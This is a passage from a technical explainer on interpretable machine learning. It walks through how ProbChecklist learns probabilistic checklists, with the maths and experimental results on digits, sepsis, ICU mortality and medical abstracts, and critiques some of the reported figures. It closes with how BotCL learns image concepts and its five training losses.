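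If an extractor ends in a sigmoid, the effect on its score also depends on how close the concept's probability p is to 0.5, because the sigmoid contributes a factor of p × (1 − p). This factor is 0.09 for the first concept, 0.24 for the second and 0.16 for the third. Multiplying these by the gradients gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.07. The second concept changes most because its probability is closest to 0.5 and it is likely to matter.

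Training raises the probability of every concept for patients with the outcome and lowers it for patients without the outcome. Each extractor therefore learns patterns that are more common in one group than in the other. A sign of good health can't count against a "yes", but an extractor can learn the absence of that sign as a concept.

The logarithm divides each gradient by the probability of the right answer, so mistakes count for more. Suppose the first two concepts each have a probability of 0.99 and the third has 0.2, still with T = 2. The third concept determines the answer only 2% of the time. If the right answer is "yes", the checklist already gives it a probability of 98%, and the effect on the third concept is about 0.02. If the right answer is "no", the effect is about 1.24, or 62 times as large. Training therefore adjusts a concept much more on examples that the other concepts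 get wrong than on those they already handle.

Two concepts from the same source may still turn out alike, because they receive the same data and similar corrections and differ only in their random starting weights. Makhija and colleagues found that such concepts often relied on nearly the same parts of the input. To discourage this, they added two penalties from an earlier method, TANGOS. One penalizes a concept for depending on many parts of the input, and the other penalizes pairs of concepts for depending on the same parts. An optional third penalty discourages differences between groups, such as men and women, in the rates of false alarms and missed cases.

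### Treating the concepts as independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the concepts are independent given the input, meaning that once the extractors have processed a patient's data, learning that one concept is true does not change the probability of another. Concepts can still occur together across patients. If low blood pressure often accompanies fast breathing, both concepts will have high probabilities for the same patients.

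The independence assumption fails when the input leaves two concepts uncertain for the same reason. Suppose a blurred image is equally likely to show either of two digits, and two concepts are both true of one digit and both false of the other. The probability that both concepts are true is 0.5, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.25. According to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), a model that treats concepts as independent can represent them correctly when the input fully determines them, but not when part of the input is hidden, as when something blocks a self-driving car's view. Even when the input fully determines the concepts, a model may fail to learn the right ones.

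In the blurred example, ProbChecklist can still produce the right final probability by giving each concept a probability of 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. But 0.71 is not the real probability of either concept. The assumption therefore distorts the meaning of the soft concepts more than it distorts the prediction.

Researchers also disagree about whether independence distorts training. Van Krieken and colleagues argued that it pushes some concepts towards certainty even when several combinations fit the rule equally well. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute this bias to training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They tested a traffic light in which two handwritten digits stood for the red and green lamps, and the label recorded whether at most one lamp was on. This label is the opposite of the answer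 given by a checklist with M = 2 and T = 2. They trained a separate network for each lamp on examples with both labels and did not find the bias.

ProbChecklist also trains on both answers, so this objection applies less to it. A pull towards 0 and 1 could even help a checklist, since its values must end up as 0 or 1 anyway.

### From probabilities to ticks

After training, ProbChecklist ticks every concept whose probability is above a cut-off, such as 0.5, and compares the number of ticks with T. Applying the cut-off can reverse a prediction. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 and T = 2, ProbChecklist ticks the first two concepts and predicts "yes". But the probability that at least two concepts are true is only 0.352, so the model would have predicted "no" without the cut-off.

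The opposite can happen too. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 give one tick and a "no", although the probability of a "yes" is 0.648. Longer lists allow larger gaps. If all 16 concepts on a list have a probability of 0.45 and T = 5, the probability of a "yes" is 0.91, but the list has no ticks to explain it.

The two predictions agree when every concept's probability is close to 0 or 1. Training often moves the probabilities toward these values because it rewards confident correct answers. But the loss measures confidence only in the final answer, and many undecided concepts can add up to a confident answer, as in the list of 16.

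Makhija and colleagues measured the effect of turning probabilities into ticks on a task with four handwritten digits per example. With one concept per digit, accuracy was 86.0% using the probabilities and 72.6% using the ticks. With four concepts per digit, it was 97.0% and 96.8%. On hourly sepsis data with three concepts per source, switching to ticks raised accuracy from 60.8% to 63.7%, but the share of sepsis cases caught fell from 55% to 35%.

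Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues avoid this mismatch in AgentScore by judging each candidate checklist on its actual true-or-false predictions. However, their search selects written rules and provides no gradient for training a network on images.

### The cost of listing every combination

Makhija and colleagues compute the probability of a "yes" by listing the combinations, as in the example with three concepts. M concepts have 2^M combinations, so each extra concept doubles the work. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about 1.07 billion.

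To save time, they keep a table of all the combinations in memory, with one row per combination and one column per concept. They report that a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory can handle up to M = 30 concepts. At one byte per entry, a table for 30 concepts takes about 32 GB, and one for 31 takes about 67 GB. This memory limit is the main reason they used only ten of the 34 variables in the hourly sepsis data, with at most three concepts each (30 in total), and discarded the rest before training.

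Training times were acceptable within this limit. ProbChecklist took 995 seconds to train with ten concepts on tabular sepsis data, compared with 667 for the 2022 integer program. With 16 concepts on digits, it took 2,773 seconds, while the integer program often failed to find an optimal solution within an hour.

Yet listing the combinations is unnecessary. A checklist only needs the number of ticks, so the calculation can go through the concepts one at a time and keep only the probability of each count. There are two ways to have k ticks after j concepts: k ticks already and a false concept, or k − 1 ticks and a true one. So

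P(k ticks after j) = P(k ticks after j − 1) × (1 − pj) + P(k − 1 ticks after j − 1) × pj.

Before the first concept, the probability of zero ticks is 1. For a checklist, all counts of T or more can share a column, because extra ticks can't reverse a "yes". With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and T = 2, the whole calculation is:

| Concepts processed | 0 ticks | 1 tick | 2 or more ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
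| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| first (0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| second (0.6) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| third (0.2) | 0.032 | 0.344 | 0.624 |

The last entry is 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.624, the same as the result of listing the combinations. The calculation takes about M × T steps, so M = 30 and T = 15 need about 450 steps instead of a billion combinations. Three concepts for each of the 34 sepsis variables would make M = 102, which even with T = 51 would take only about 5,200 steps. The limit of 30 therefore comes from ProbChecklist's implementation, not from checklists themselves.

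The number of heads in a series of coin flips with unequal probabilities follows a Poisson binomial distribution. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a survey, notes that brute force takes a lot of computation when there are many flips, and covers efficient exact methods. *Fast Exact Inference for Recursive Cardinality Models* (Tarlow, Swersky and colleagues, 2012) traces the step-by-step calculation to a 1981 paper by Gail and colleagues. It also describes a faster method for very long lists, which splits the list into halves, computes the counts for each half and combines them.

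The calculation also works for training because it consists of additions and multiplications, so standard software can compute its gradients. Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues used it for training a year before ProbChecklist, in *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023). In one of their tasks, a network learned to classify individual items from labels that recorded only whether a group contained at least one positive item. Their loss for that task is ProbChecklist's loss with T = 1. They point out that the method also covers any range of counts, which includes "at least T". They work with logarithms to keep very small probabilities from being rounded to zero. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) used the same calculation for the number of active units in a layer of a neural network.

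Makhija and colleagues instead suggested sampling some of the combinations and approximating the result. One method they cite, *SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), draws random sets of exactly k true concepts, passes them through the rest of a model, and estimates the gradients from exact probabilities. It suits models that must select a fixed number of items, such as the ten words that best explain a prediction. The method would need some adaptation for a checklist, where the number of ticks has to vary because it determines the answer. Sampling would also add random error to a quantity that is quick to compute exactly. The first algorithm in *SIMPLE* is the step-by-step calculation, with a proof that it is exact.

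### Settings found by trial and error

The integer programs choose the number of items and the threshold themselves, within limits set by the user. ProbChecklist leaves both to the user, because gradients can't adjust whole numbers. There are three main settings to search:

- The number of concepts per source. Makhija and colleagues tried only two or three values, and used the same value for every source. They suggest that experts could choose fewer concepts for measurements that rarely change.
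- The threshold T. They report trying values between a quarter and a half of M.
- The cut-off for a tick. They chose it on validation data, and a user can lower it to catch more cases at the price of more false alarms.

ProbChecklist can shorten a checklist after training by removing concepts that are never true in the training data. The experiments produced no such concepts, so the user's choice determined the checklist's length.

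The threshold T can greatly affect accuracy. On the digits with M = 16, accuracy was 91.8% with T = 8, 97.2% with T = 9 and 81.4% with T = 12. The best of these values is just outside the range that Makhija and colleagues recommend searching. Because T is part of the loss, the concepts adapt to it during training, so testing another value properly requires retraining.

A user can change the cut-off without retraining, but the evidence on its effect is unclear. Accuracy on the digits was 97.2% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 63.9% with 0.4. The reported share of positive examples caught fell from 100% at 0.4 to 92.6% at 0.25. This cannot happen in a single trained model with a fixed T, because lowering the cut-off can only add ticks. The figures may come from separately trained models, in which case the cut-off alone may not explain the drop in accuracy.

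### Integer weights and decision trees

Makhija and colleagues also propose letting some items count for more than others. Each concept would have a trainable weight, which multiplies its probability before the usual calculation. After training, the user would convert the weights to whole numbers, add up the ones for the ticked items, and compare the total with a threshold. Weighting makes a checklist harder to read, because the threshold becomes a score instead of a count of ticked items.

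They report no experiments with this version, and its training does not match its use. In training, a weight of one half lowers a concept's probability from 0.9 to 0.45, but the concept still counts as a full tick when it is true. In use, the same concept would get a definite tick worth half as much. If the weights were fixed in advance, the step-by-step calculation could handle them exactly. A true concept with a weight of 3 would move the running total three columns to the right instead of one.

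The other extension replaces each item with a small decision tree. A tree with two layers first checks concept A. If A is false, the result is the value of concept B, and if A is true, the result is the value of concept C. The probability that the item is true is therefore

(1 − a) × b + a × c,

where a, b and c are the probabilities of the three concepts. With values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, this is 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56, which then goes into the checklist calculation like any other probability. Such an item could, for example, apply one heart rate cut-off to older patients and another to younger ones.

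In early attempts, some concepts in the trees were always true or always false, so they contributed nothing. Makhija and colleagues added penalties to encourage concepts to differ from one another and divide the examples evenly. For a single tree on artificial data, this raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93.

A checklist of three trees with T = 2 reached only 0.65, also on artificial data. Training had to find every concept in all three trees from one yes-or-no label per example, which does not identify which tree was wrong. The user also has to choose the depth and arrangement of the trees, and because of this extra work Makhija and colleagues did not test the trees on medical records.

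## What ProbChecklist's experiments found

Makhija and colleagues tested ProbChecklist on one artificial task, for which they wrote the correct checklist themselves, and on three medical tasks: predicting sepsis, predicting death in intensive care, and recognizing medical abstracts about tumours. Negative examples outnumber positive ones in all four, so a program that always answers "no" gets most examples right. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with that program's accuracy.

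All figures in the table except M are percentages. Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct. The integer program column gives the more accurate of the two earlier methods, and the last column gives the accuracy of a neural network without a checklist.

| Task | M | Always "no" | ProbChecklist accuracy | Precision | Recall | Integer program accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
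| Four digits | 16 | 79.6 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 79.6 | 94.7 |
| Sepsis, summary numbers | 10 | about 63 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 34.5 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Sepsis, hourly readings | 30 | about 61 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 35.4 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 20 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 64.2 | 24.7 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| Tumours in abstracts | 6 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.0 | 81.8 |

### Four digits with a known checklist

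No medical dataset comes with a correct checklist to compare against, so Makhija and colleagues made one from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example is a sequence of four images, and its label is "yes" if at least three of these conditions hold:

- the first digit is even;
- the second digit is odd;
- the third digit is 4, 5 or 6;
- the fourth digit is 6, 7, 8 or 9.

If all digits were equally common, the conditions would hold 50%, 50%, 30% and 40% of the time, and at least three would hold in 20.5% of sequences. The actual share is 20.44%, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right 79.56% of the time.

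ProbChecklist received the images and the final labels, but not the digits or the conditions. With four concepts per image, it found about 475 of the 511 positive sequences in the test set and raised about 44 false alarms among the other 1,989. The same kind of extractor followed by a weighted sum was 95.0% accurate but found only 83.6% of the positives. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network did about as well on average, though accuracy varied by more than four points between runs. The task favors ProbChecklist because a checklist produced the labels.

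The integer program's accuracy was 79.56% with a recall of zero, the same as always predicting negative. Makhija and colleagues had given the solver features from a pretrained image network. It returned what looked like real checklists, with 13 or 14 items and T = 8, but no test sequence reached eight ticks. ProbChecklist's 17-point lead is therefore a lead over always predicting negative. It shows that the integer program failed on these features, but not how well it would do with better ones.

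### Sepsis

On the ten summary numbers, ProbChecklist did no better than always answering "no", and the other methods gained at most about two points. Its items were easy to read, such as whether the last direct bilirubin reading was at least 7.352. But its recall averaged 34.5%, with a standard deviation of 31.6 points, so some runs must have caught very few cases and others most of them. Makhija and colleagues printed a checklist from one of the better runs. Among 1,000 patients, 370 of them with sepsis, it would catch about 279 cases and raise about 252 false alarms.

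With hourly readings, the extractors could also detect sudden rises and falls. The reported recall and specificity (the share of negative examples that a model gets right) are consistent with test sets that are about 39% positive, where always answering "no" would be about 61% accurate. ProbChecklist's 63.7% accuracy is slightly better, but with only 256 patients in each test set, chance alone typically moves a single accuracy figure by about three points.

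The evidence that discarding 24 of the 34 variables lowered accuracy is unreliable. It comes from a comparison with a neural network that had access to all 34 and reportedly reached 67.2% accuracy, but the network's recall of 28.1% and specificity of 83.5% in the same row of results imply an accuracy of only about 62%.

### Deaths in intensive care

The mortality task used a day of hourly readings for ten variables, including heart rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count. Makhija and colleagues removed some survivors from the data so that 25% of the patients had died. Predicting that every patient survived would therefore be 75% accurate. ProbChecklist was 77.6% accurate, and its accuracy varied by about half a point between runs. Among 1,000 such patients, it would flag about 62 of the 250 who died and about 35 of the 750 who survived. Most of its warnings would be right, but it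 would miss about three quarters of the deaths.

When Makhija and colleagues chose the cut-off for a tick to maximize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, recall rose to 58% and accuracy fell to 71.5%. The checklist would then catch about 145 of the 250 deaths and raise about 180 false alarms. This version is no longer more accurate than always answering "no", but it is probably more useful on a ward.

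The same choice, picking the checklist with the best F1 score, worked badly for sepsis. With 20 concepts, that checklist flagged 98% of the patients with sepsis and 99% of those without it. If 39% of patients have sepsis, always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 0.56, while ProbChecklist's precision and recall on the hourly readings give only 0.45. When the concepts carry little information, choosing for F1 tends to produce a checklist that answers "yes" for almost everyone, whereas choosing for accuracy tends to produce one that almost always answers "no".

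The mortality data also offer the clearest evidence on whether using a checklist reduces accuracy. Makhija and colleagues trained the same networks with a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. These networks reached 76.4% accuracy, while the checklists in that comparison reached 76.6%, so requiring the model to count ticks did not measurably reduce accuracy.

They tested the optional penalty on differences between groups here too, and report that it cut the gap in false-alarm rates between women and men from 31.1 to 8.9 points. The overall results contradict the 31.1 figure. Before the penalty, accuracy was 76.0% and recall 11.7%, which implies an overall false-alarm rate below 3%. A 31-point gap would be possible only if one sex made up less than a tenth of the survivors.

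### Tumours in medical abstracts

ProbChecklist's best medical result came from text. Makhija and colleagues used a version of BERT pretrained on clinical notes to turn each abstract of five to seven sentences into six true-or-false concepts. They left BERT's own weights unchanged. The checklist required three of the six concepts to be true.

Of the 2,888 test abstracts, 633 were about tumours. ProbChecklist found about 394 of them and raised about 246 false alarms. Its accuracy was five points higher than always answering "not about tumours" would give. A weighted sum on BERT's output found only about 87, with about 27 false alarms, and its accuracy was 80.2%. Part of the difference in recall may come from the choice of cut-off, since lowering the weighted sum's threshold can make it flag more abstracts. The neural network's figures contain an error. It reportedly found 7% of the tumour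 abstracts, which would limit its accuracy on this test set to 79.6%, but its stated accuracy is 81.8%.

Later work has not established how ProbChecklist compares with newer methods on medical data. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues did not include ProbChecklist when they compared AgentScore with other scoring methods.

### One to five concepts per image

The digits are best for studying the number of concepts because the right number is known to be one per image. Makhija and colleagues tried up to five. The table shows, in percent, the accuracy of the probabilities and of the ticks, followed by the precision and recall of the ticks.

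| Concepts per image | M | T | Accuracy, probabilities | Accuracy, ticks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 86.0 | 72.6 | 42.7 | 97.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 75.2 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.4 on average | 97.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 92.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.4 on average | 97.0 | 96.7 | 91.8 | 92.0 |

With one concept per image, the checklist had the same size and threshold as the true one, but classifying sequences by its ticks was less accurate than always answering "no". The ticks misclassified a third of the negative sequences as positive. Using the probabilities instead identified only 41% of the positive sequences. Concepts with probabilities close to the cut-off can cause both problems at once.

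A second concept per image raised the accuracy of the ticks by 20 points, and a third raised it by almost 4 more. Further concepts made the checklist longer without improving accuracy.

For sepsis, accuracy did not improve with more concepts. With 10, 20 and 30 concepts on the hourly readings, the ticks were 63.7%, 63.0% and 63.7% accurate. Makhija and colleagues describe the trend as similar to the one for digits, with a marked improvement from one concept per variable to two, but in their figures only recall improved, from 23% to 34%, while precision fell slightly. If the ten variables contain little information about sepsis, learning more concepts from them can't add what is missing.

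### Why four items were not enough

The true rule needs only one fact about each image, and a neural network with a single output can learn to recognize odd digits, so a four-item checklist could have been nearly perfect. It is therefore more likely that training did not find this checklist than that one concept can't represent everything relevant in an image, which is the explanation Makhija and colleagues suggest.

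The labels give each extractor little guidance. Whether the second digit is odd affects the label only when exactly two of the other three conditions hold, which happens in about 29% of sequences. The condition for each of the other images affects the label in between 29% and 35% of sequences.

With extra concepts, the checklist can classify a sequence correctly even when some of the concepts are wrong. If an extractor learns three copies of the right concept for each image, a sequence that meets three conditions gets nine ticks and one that meets two gets six, so any threshold T from 7 to 9 reproduces the true rule. With T = 7, a positive sequence can lose two ticks and still be classified correctly. In general, d copies allow any T from 2d + 1 to 3d. The thresholds in the sweep were 3, 5 and 7 for one, two and three concepts per image, which match 2d + 1. For five concepts, the average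 threshold was 9.4, below the required 11, so those concepts can't all have been exact copies.

There are theoretical reasons why training might fail without the spare concepts. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that losses like ProbChecklist's are non-convex for all but the simplest rules, so the average of two perfect solutions can be worse than either. For a positive sequence with T = 3, the concept values 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1 both give the right answer a probability of 1. Their average, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, gives it a probability of only 0.75.

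They also proved that the perfect solutions are often disconnected, so training can't move from one to another without passing through worse ones. Checklists avoid this second problem. For a "yes" with T = 3, at least three of the four concepts must equal 1, and all the perfect solutions meet where all four equal 1. For a "no", at least two concepts must equal 0, and the perfect solutions meet where all four equal 0. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires dispute that independence makes learning harder at all.

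Research on simpler networks provides a closer parallel. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of their units, trained to imitate another network of the same kind. When both had the same number of units, training often got stuck at a poor solution that no small adjustment could improve. A few extra units made this much rarer. But *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that for some such networks, such poor solutions remain however many units are added.

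None of this identifies the cause in ProbChecklist. A direct test would be to train four extractors on the true conditions, combine them into a checklist with T = 3, and continue with ProbChecklist's own training. If accuracy stayed high, the four-item checklist would be a good solution that training normally fails to reach.

### Sensitivity to the threshold

The results for different values of T also point to training as the problem. With 16 concepts, accuracy peaked at T = 9 and fell on both sides (all figures except T are percentages):

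| T | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.8 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 40.6 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 62.6 | 96.5 |
| 8 | 91.8 | 72.5 | 96.5 |
| 9 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 96.4 | 88.5 | 94.9 |
| 12 | 81.4 | 52.5 | 97.7 |
| 14 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 100.0 |

Recall rose again at high thresholds, which is possible only because the concepts adapt to T in training.

A checklist with 16 concepts can express the true rule at every threshold in the table except T = 2, where any two conditions would produce a "yes" because each must add at least one tick. At T = 14, the checklist needs four correct concepts and eleven that are always true, because 11 + 3 = 14.

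The results at the two extremes are almost exactly what a checklist would get by flagging every sequence that meets at least two conditions. If all digits are equally common, 57% of sequences meet at least two, and flagging them all gives an accuracy of 63.5%, a precision of 36.0% and a recall of 100%. At T = 14, a checklist would do this if twelve concepts were always true instead of eleven. So these models may have learned the right four conditions but required only two of them to be met instead of three.

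Raising the cut-off for a tick from 0.5 to 0.6 made little difference, and accuracy at 0.6 was 96.6%. The results at 0.4 were much worse and again match those of a checklist that requires only two conditions. Makhija and colleagues also list results for 0.25 and 0.75, but the accuracy, precision and recall in those rows are inconsistent with a dataset in which 20.44% of sequences are positive.

### Making concepts depend on few and different pixels

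Makhija and colleagues computed gradient attributions to see what an image concept responds to. A pixel's gradient attribution is the rate at which the concept's value changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the concept's value from 0.500 to 0.503, the attribution is 0.3. A negative attribution means brightening the pixel lowers the value. Coloring each pixel by its attribution, red for positive and blue for negative, produces a heat map.

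These maps show only how small pixel changes affect a concept's probability. When a concept is almost certainly true, slightly changing any one pixel barely affects that probability, so the map can be faint even over a stroke the concept depends on.

Without any penalty, the heat maps of two concepts from the same image were nearly identical. The two TANGOS penalties, meant to prevent this, add the following to the loss:

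first weight × size + second weight × overlap

The size is the sum of the absolute values of a concept's attributions over all pixels, averaged over concepts and examples. This penalty pushes every attribution towards zero with the same force, so weak ones tend to vanish and a few strong ones remain. The overlap compares the attributions of two concepts on the same image. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if the concepts share no pixels. For example, with three pixels, attributions of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and of 0.2, 0.1, 0 overlap completely, while neither overlaps with 0, 0, 0.5.

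The formula that Makhija and colleagues give differs slightly from the original method in *TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023). *TANGOS* ignores the sign of the overlap, so two concepts that react in exactly opposite ways to the same pixels get the full penalty. The formula from Makhija and colleagues keeps the sign, so it rewards such a pair.

Jeffares and colleagues originally designed TANGOS for tables of measurements, to help networks make better predictions on new data. The columns of a table have names, but when a concept depends on only a few pixels, someone still has to look at them and decide what they have in common.

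Makhija and colleagues tried several strengths on the digits. The accuracy, precision and recall in the table are percentages.

| Weight on size | Weight on overlap | Accuracy, 2 per image | Precision, 2 per image | Recall, 2 per image | Accuracy, 4 per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.5 | 82.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 93.4 | 76.1 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
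| 10 | 1 | 79.3 | 48.5 | 97.8 | 78.9 |

Mild penalties reduced accuracy only slightly, especially with four concepts per image. But the concepts that Makhija and colleagues could describe as simple strokes and curves came from the strongest setting, where accuracy was no better than always answering "no". The checklist was still far more informative than a constant answer. With two concepts per image, it found about 500 of the 511 positive sequences, though it also raised about 530 false alarms.

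### Reading the strokes

At this setting, Makhija and colleagues examined the two concepts for the second image, where the true condition is that the digit is odd, and showed seven examples. The first concept depended mainly on the upper half of the image, and they interpreted it as a horizontal line or slight curve there. The second depended on the center, and they interpreted it as a vertical line.

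| Digit | Line or slight curve in upper half | Vertical line | Odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | no |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes |

In these examples, an odd digit makes both concepts true, while an even digit makes at most one true. But a checklist only adds up the ticks, so it can't require both to come from the same image. Suppose T was 5, as in the earlier sweep with two concepts per image. If only the first and third digits met their conditions, those two images could give four ticks. A 4 in second place would add a fifth and produce a false "yes". Extra ticks like this may explain why the precision was so low.

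The seven examples include no 1 or 3. A handwritten 1 usually has no horizontal line in its upper half, and a 3 has no vertical line, so if the concept descriptions are right, each of these odd digits should get at most one tick. Either the checklist often misclassifies them, or the concepts detect something other than the strokes in their descriptions.

Without the penalty, the two concepts were nearly redundant but identified odd digits correctly. Both could fairly be described as "the digit is odd", which is the item on the true checklist. With the strong penalty, each concept captured only part of that item but was easier to describe as a shape.

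Makhija and colleagues also applied the penalties to the mortality data, again with two concepts per variable. One heart rate concept depended mostly on hours 11 to 16. Among the eight patients they looked at, it was false for those with a sudden peak around that time and true for those whose heart rate was steady or fluctuated slightly. The emphasis on particular hours is medically odd, since a similar peak at hour 20 would affect the concept much less.

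### Word lists for text concepts

For the medical abstracts, Makhija and colleagues described the concepts with words instead of heat maps. For each concept, they trained a decision tree to predict whether the concept was true from the abstract's tokens (the words and word fragments that BERT processes). They then listed the tokens in the first five layers of the tree, without repeats. Some of these tokens make the concept more likely to be true when they are present, and others when they are absent.

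The resulting lists are easy to read but hard to interpret. In Makhija and colleagues' example, one concept has the tokens "Tumor", "Cancer" and "ymph", presumably a fragment of "lymph". Another has "Dose", "Survival", "U" and "Cells". "Survival" and "Blood" each appear in three of the six lists, so it isn't obvious how those concepts differ.

The lists also leave out how the tokens combine, although in a decision tree the effect of one token can depend on which others are present. BERT computes the actual concept from whole sentences, so "cancer" and "no sign of cancer" can affect it differently, though both contain the token "cancer". Makhija and colleagues do not report how often the trees' outputs match the concepts they describe. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the model would mark a concept true for an abstract that matches its list.

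The researchers acknowledge that describing the image and time series concepts depends largely on visual inspection and expert knowledge, and that making learned concepts interpretable needs more work. They did no user study, so it is unknown whether clinicians would describe the concepts the same way, or could use those descriptions to predict which concepts would be ticked for a new patient.

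## BotCL: recognizing images by which learned concepts are present

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Bottleneck Concept Learner, or BotCL, a year before ProbChecklist. ProbChecklist makes one yes-or-no prediction, while BotCL chooses among as many as 200 classes and shows where in the image it found each concept. BotCL learns its concepts from the class labels alone. Its classification head receives one number per concept, near 0 if the concept is absent and near 1 if it is present.

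### From a photograph to a list of concepts

Take a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. BotCL processes it in four steps:

1. ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained on other images, turns the photograph into a feature map. This is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, with 128 numbers describing each square. BotCL adds information about each square's position.
2. Each concept has a prototype, a list of numbers that training adjusts. BotCL compares the prototype with every square and uses the sigmoid function to turn each result into a value between 0 and 1. These 49 values are the concept's attention map.
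3. BotCL adds up the 49 values and applies tanh, a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the sum grows. The result is the soft concept.
4. A linear layer multiplies each soft concept by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

Laying a concept's attention map over the photograph shows which part of the bird the concept covers. For the blackbird, the five most important concepts covered parts such as the head, wing, back and feet. To find out what a concept means in general, a person looks at the training images with the highest values for it, along with their attention maps.

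The third step can make a map misleading. Full attention on one square gives a soft concept of 0.76, and on two squares it gives 0.96. But an attention of only 0.02 on each of the 49 squares gives 0.75, so a concept can count as present even though its map is almost blank.

### Weights instead of a count

The score of a class is

w1 × t1 + w2 × t2 + ... + wM × tM,

where t1 to tM are the soft concepts and w1 to wM are that class's weights. With 50 concepts and 200 bird species, the head has 10,000 weights, while the head of a checklist has one adjustable number, T.

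The weights allow many classes to share one set of concepts. Counting how many of 50 concepts are present gives only 51 possible results, so recognizing 200 species by counting would require a separate checklist for each species. In BotCL, a yellow head can count in favor of one species and against another. Wang and colleagues interpret a positive weight as a sign that the concept and the class occur together, and a negative weight as a sign that they rarely do. This interpretation is approximate because training adjusts all the weights together. If two concepts nearly always appear together, one can have a large positive weight and the other a negative weight for the same class.

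Despite its extra weights, this head can't represent every checklist, because it has no constant term to serve as the threshold T. For example, under the rule "at least two of three", a single tick must give a "no", so no concept's weight for "yes" can exceed its weight for "no". But then two ticks can't produce a "yes" either. The head can represent this rule only if another concept is present in every image, so that its weights act as the threshold.

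### An explained prediction

A concept's contribution to a class is its value times its weight, according to the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023). In the supplement's example, a handwritten 7 activates five of BotCL's 20 concepts, and concepts 3 and 8 are among the most decisive. The table shows how contributions add up to such a prediction, using real concepts, each with a value of 1, and weights invented for illustration.

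| Concept | What it seems to mark | Weight for "7" | Weight for "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | the gap where a stroke would complete a circle | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 8 | the lower end of a slanted line | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 11 | a horizontal line above and part of a curve below | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 and 15 together | other parts of the digit | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The prediction is "7". Without concept 3, the totals would be 4.5 and 5.5, and the prediction would change to "9".

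Wang and colleagues did a similar test with a decoder, a network that redraws the digit from its concepts. When they set concept 3 to zero, the decoder redrew every 7 in their examples with a closed loop at the top, so that it looked like a 9. This is good evidence of how the decoder uses the concept, but the head has its own weights and could use it differently.

For the blackbird, the researchers searched for the eight photographs with the most similar concept values. When they set the yellow-head concept to zero, more of the matches were black-headed birds. Removing the feet concept did not change the matches, since feet are visible in photographs of most species.

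### The five training terms

BotCL's loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

classification + 0.1 × self-supervision + 0.01 × consistency + 0.05 × distinctness + 0.1 × binary values.

**Classification.** As in ProbChecklist, the loss is −log(probability of the right class). With many classes, the model computes each probability by exponentiating the class's score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentiated scores.

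**Self-supervision.** The concepts have no labels, so Wang and colleagues added another training signal, which has two versions. In the reconstruction version, a decoder reconstructs the image from the soft concepts, and the loss is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, summed over pixels. This encourages concepts that describe what the image looks like.

The contrastive version compares pairs of images instead. It first computes their agreement, which is the sum over all concepts of

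(2t − 1) × (2t′ − 1),

where t and t′ are the concept's values in the two images. If all values are 0 or 1, the agreement is the number of concepts on which the images match minus the number on which they differ. The loss for a pair is

- −log(sigmoid(agreement)) if the images belong to the same class;
- −log(1 − sigmoid(agreement)) if they belong to different classes.

Suppose there are 20 concepts. Two images of the same species with identical concepts have a loss of almost zero. Two images of different species that match on 18 concepts and differ on two have an agreement of 16 and a loss of 16. If they differ on ten, the loss falls to 0.69. The term therefore pushes different species towards very different sets of concepts, even when the birds look alike.

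Most pairs come from different classes, so BotCL gives the rarer matching pairs more weight. If 2% of pairs match, each matching pair gets a weight of 0.98 and every other pair gets 0.02, so the two groups have equal total weight.

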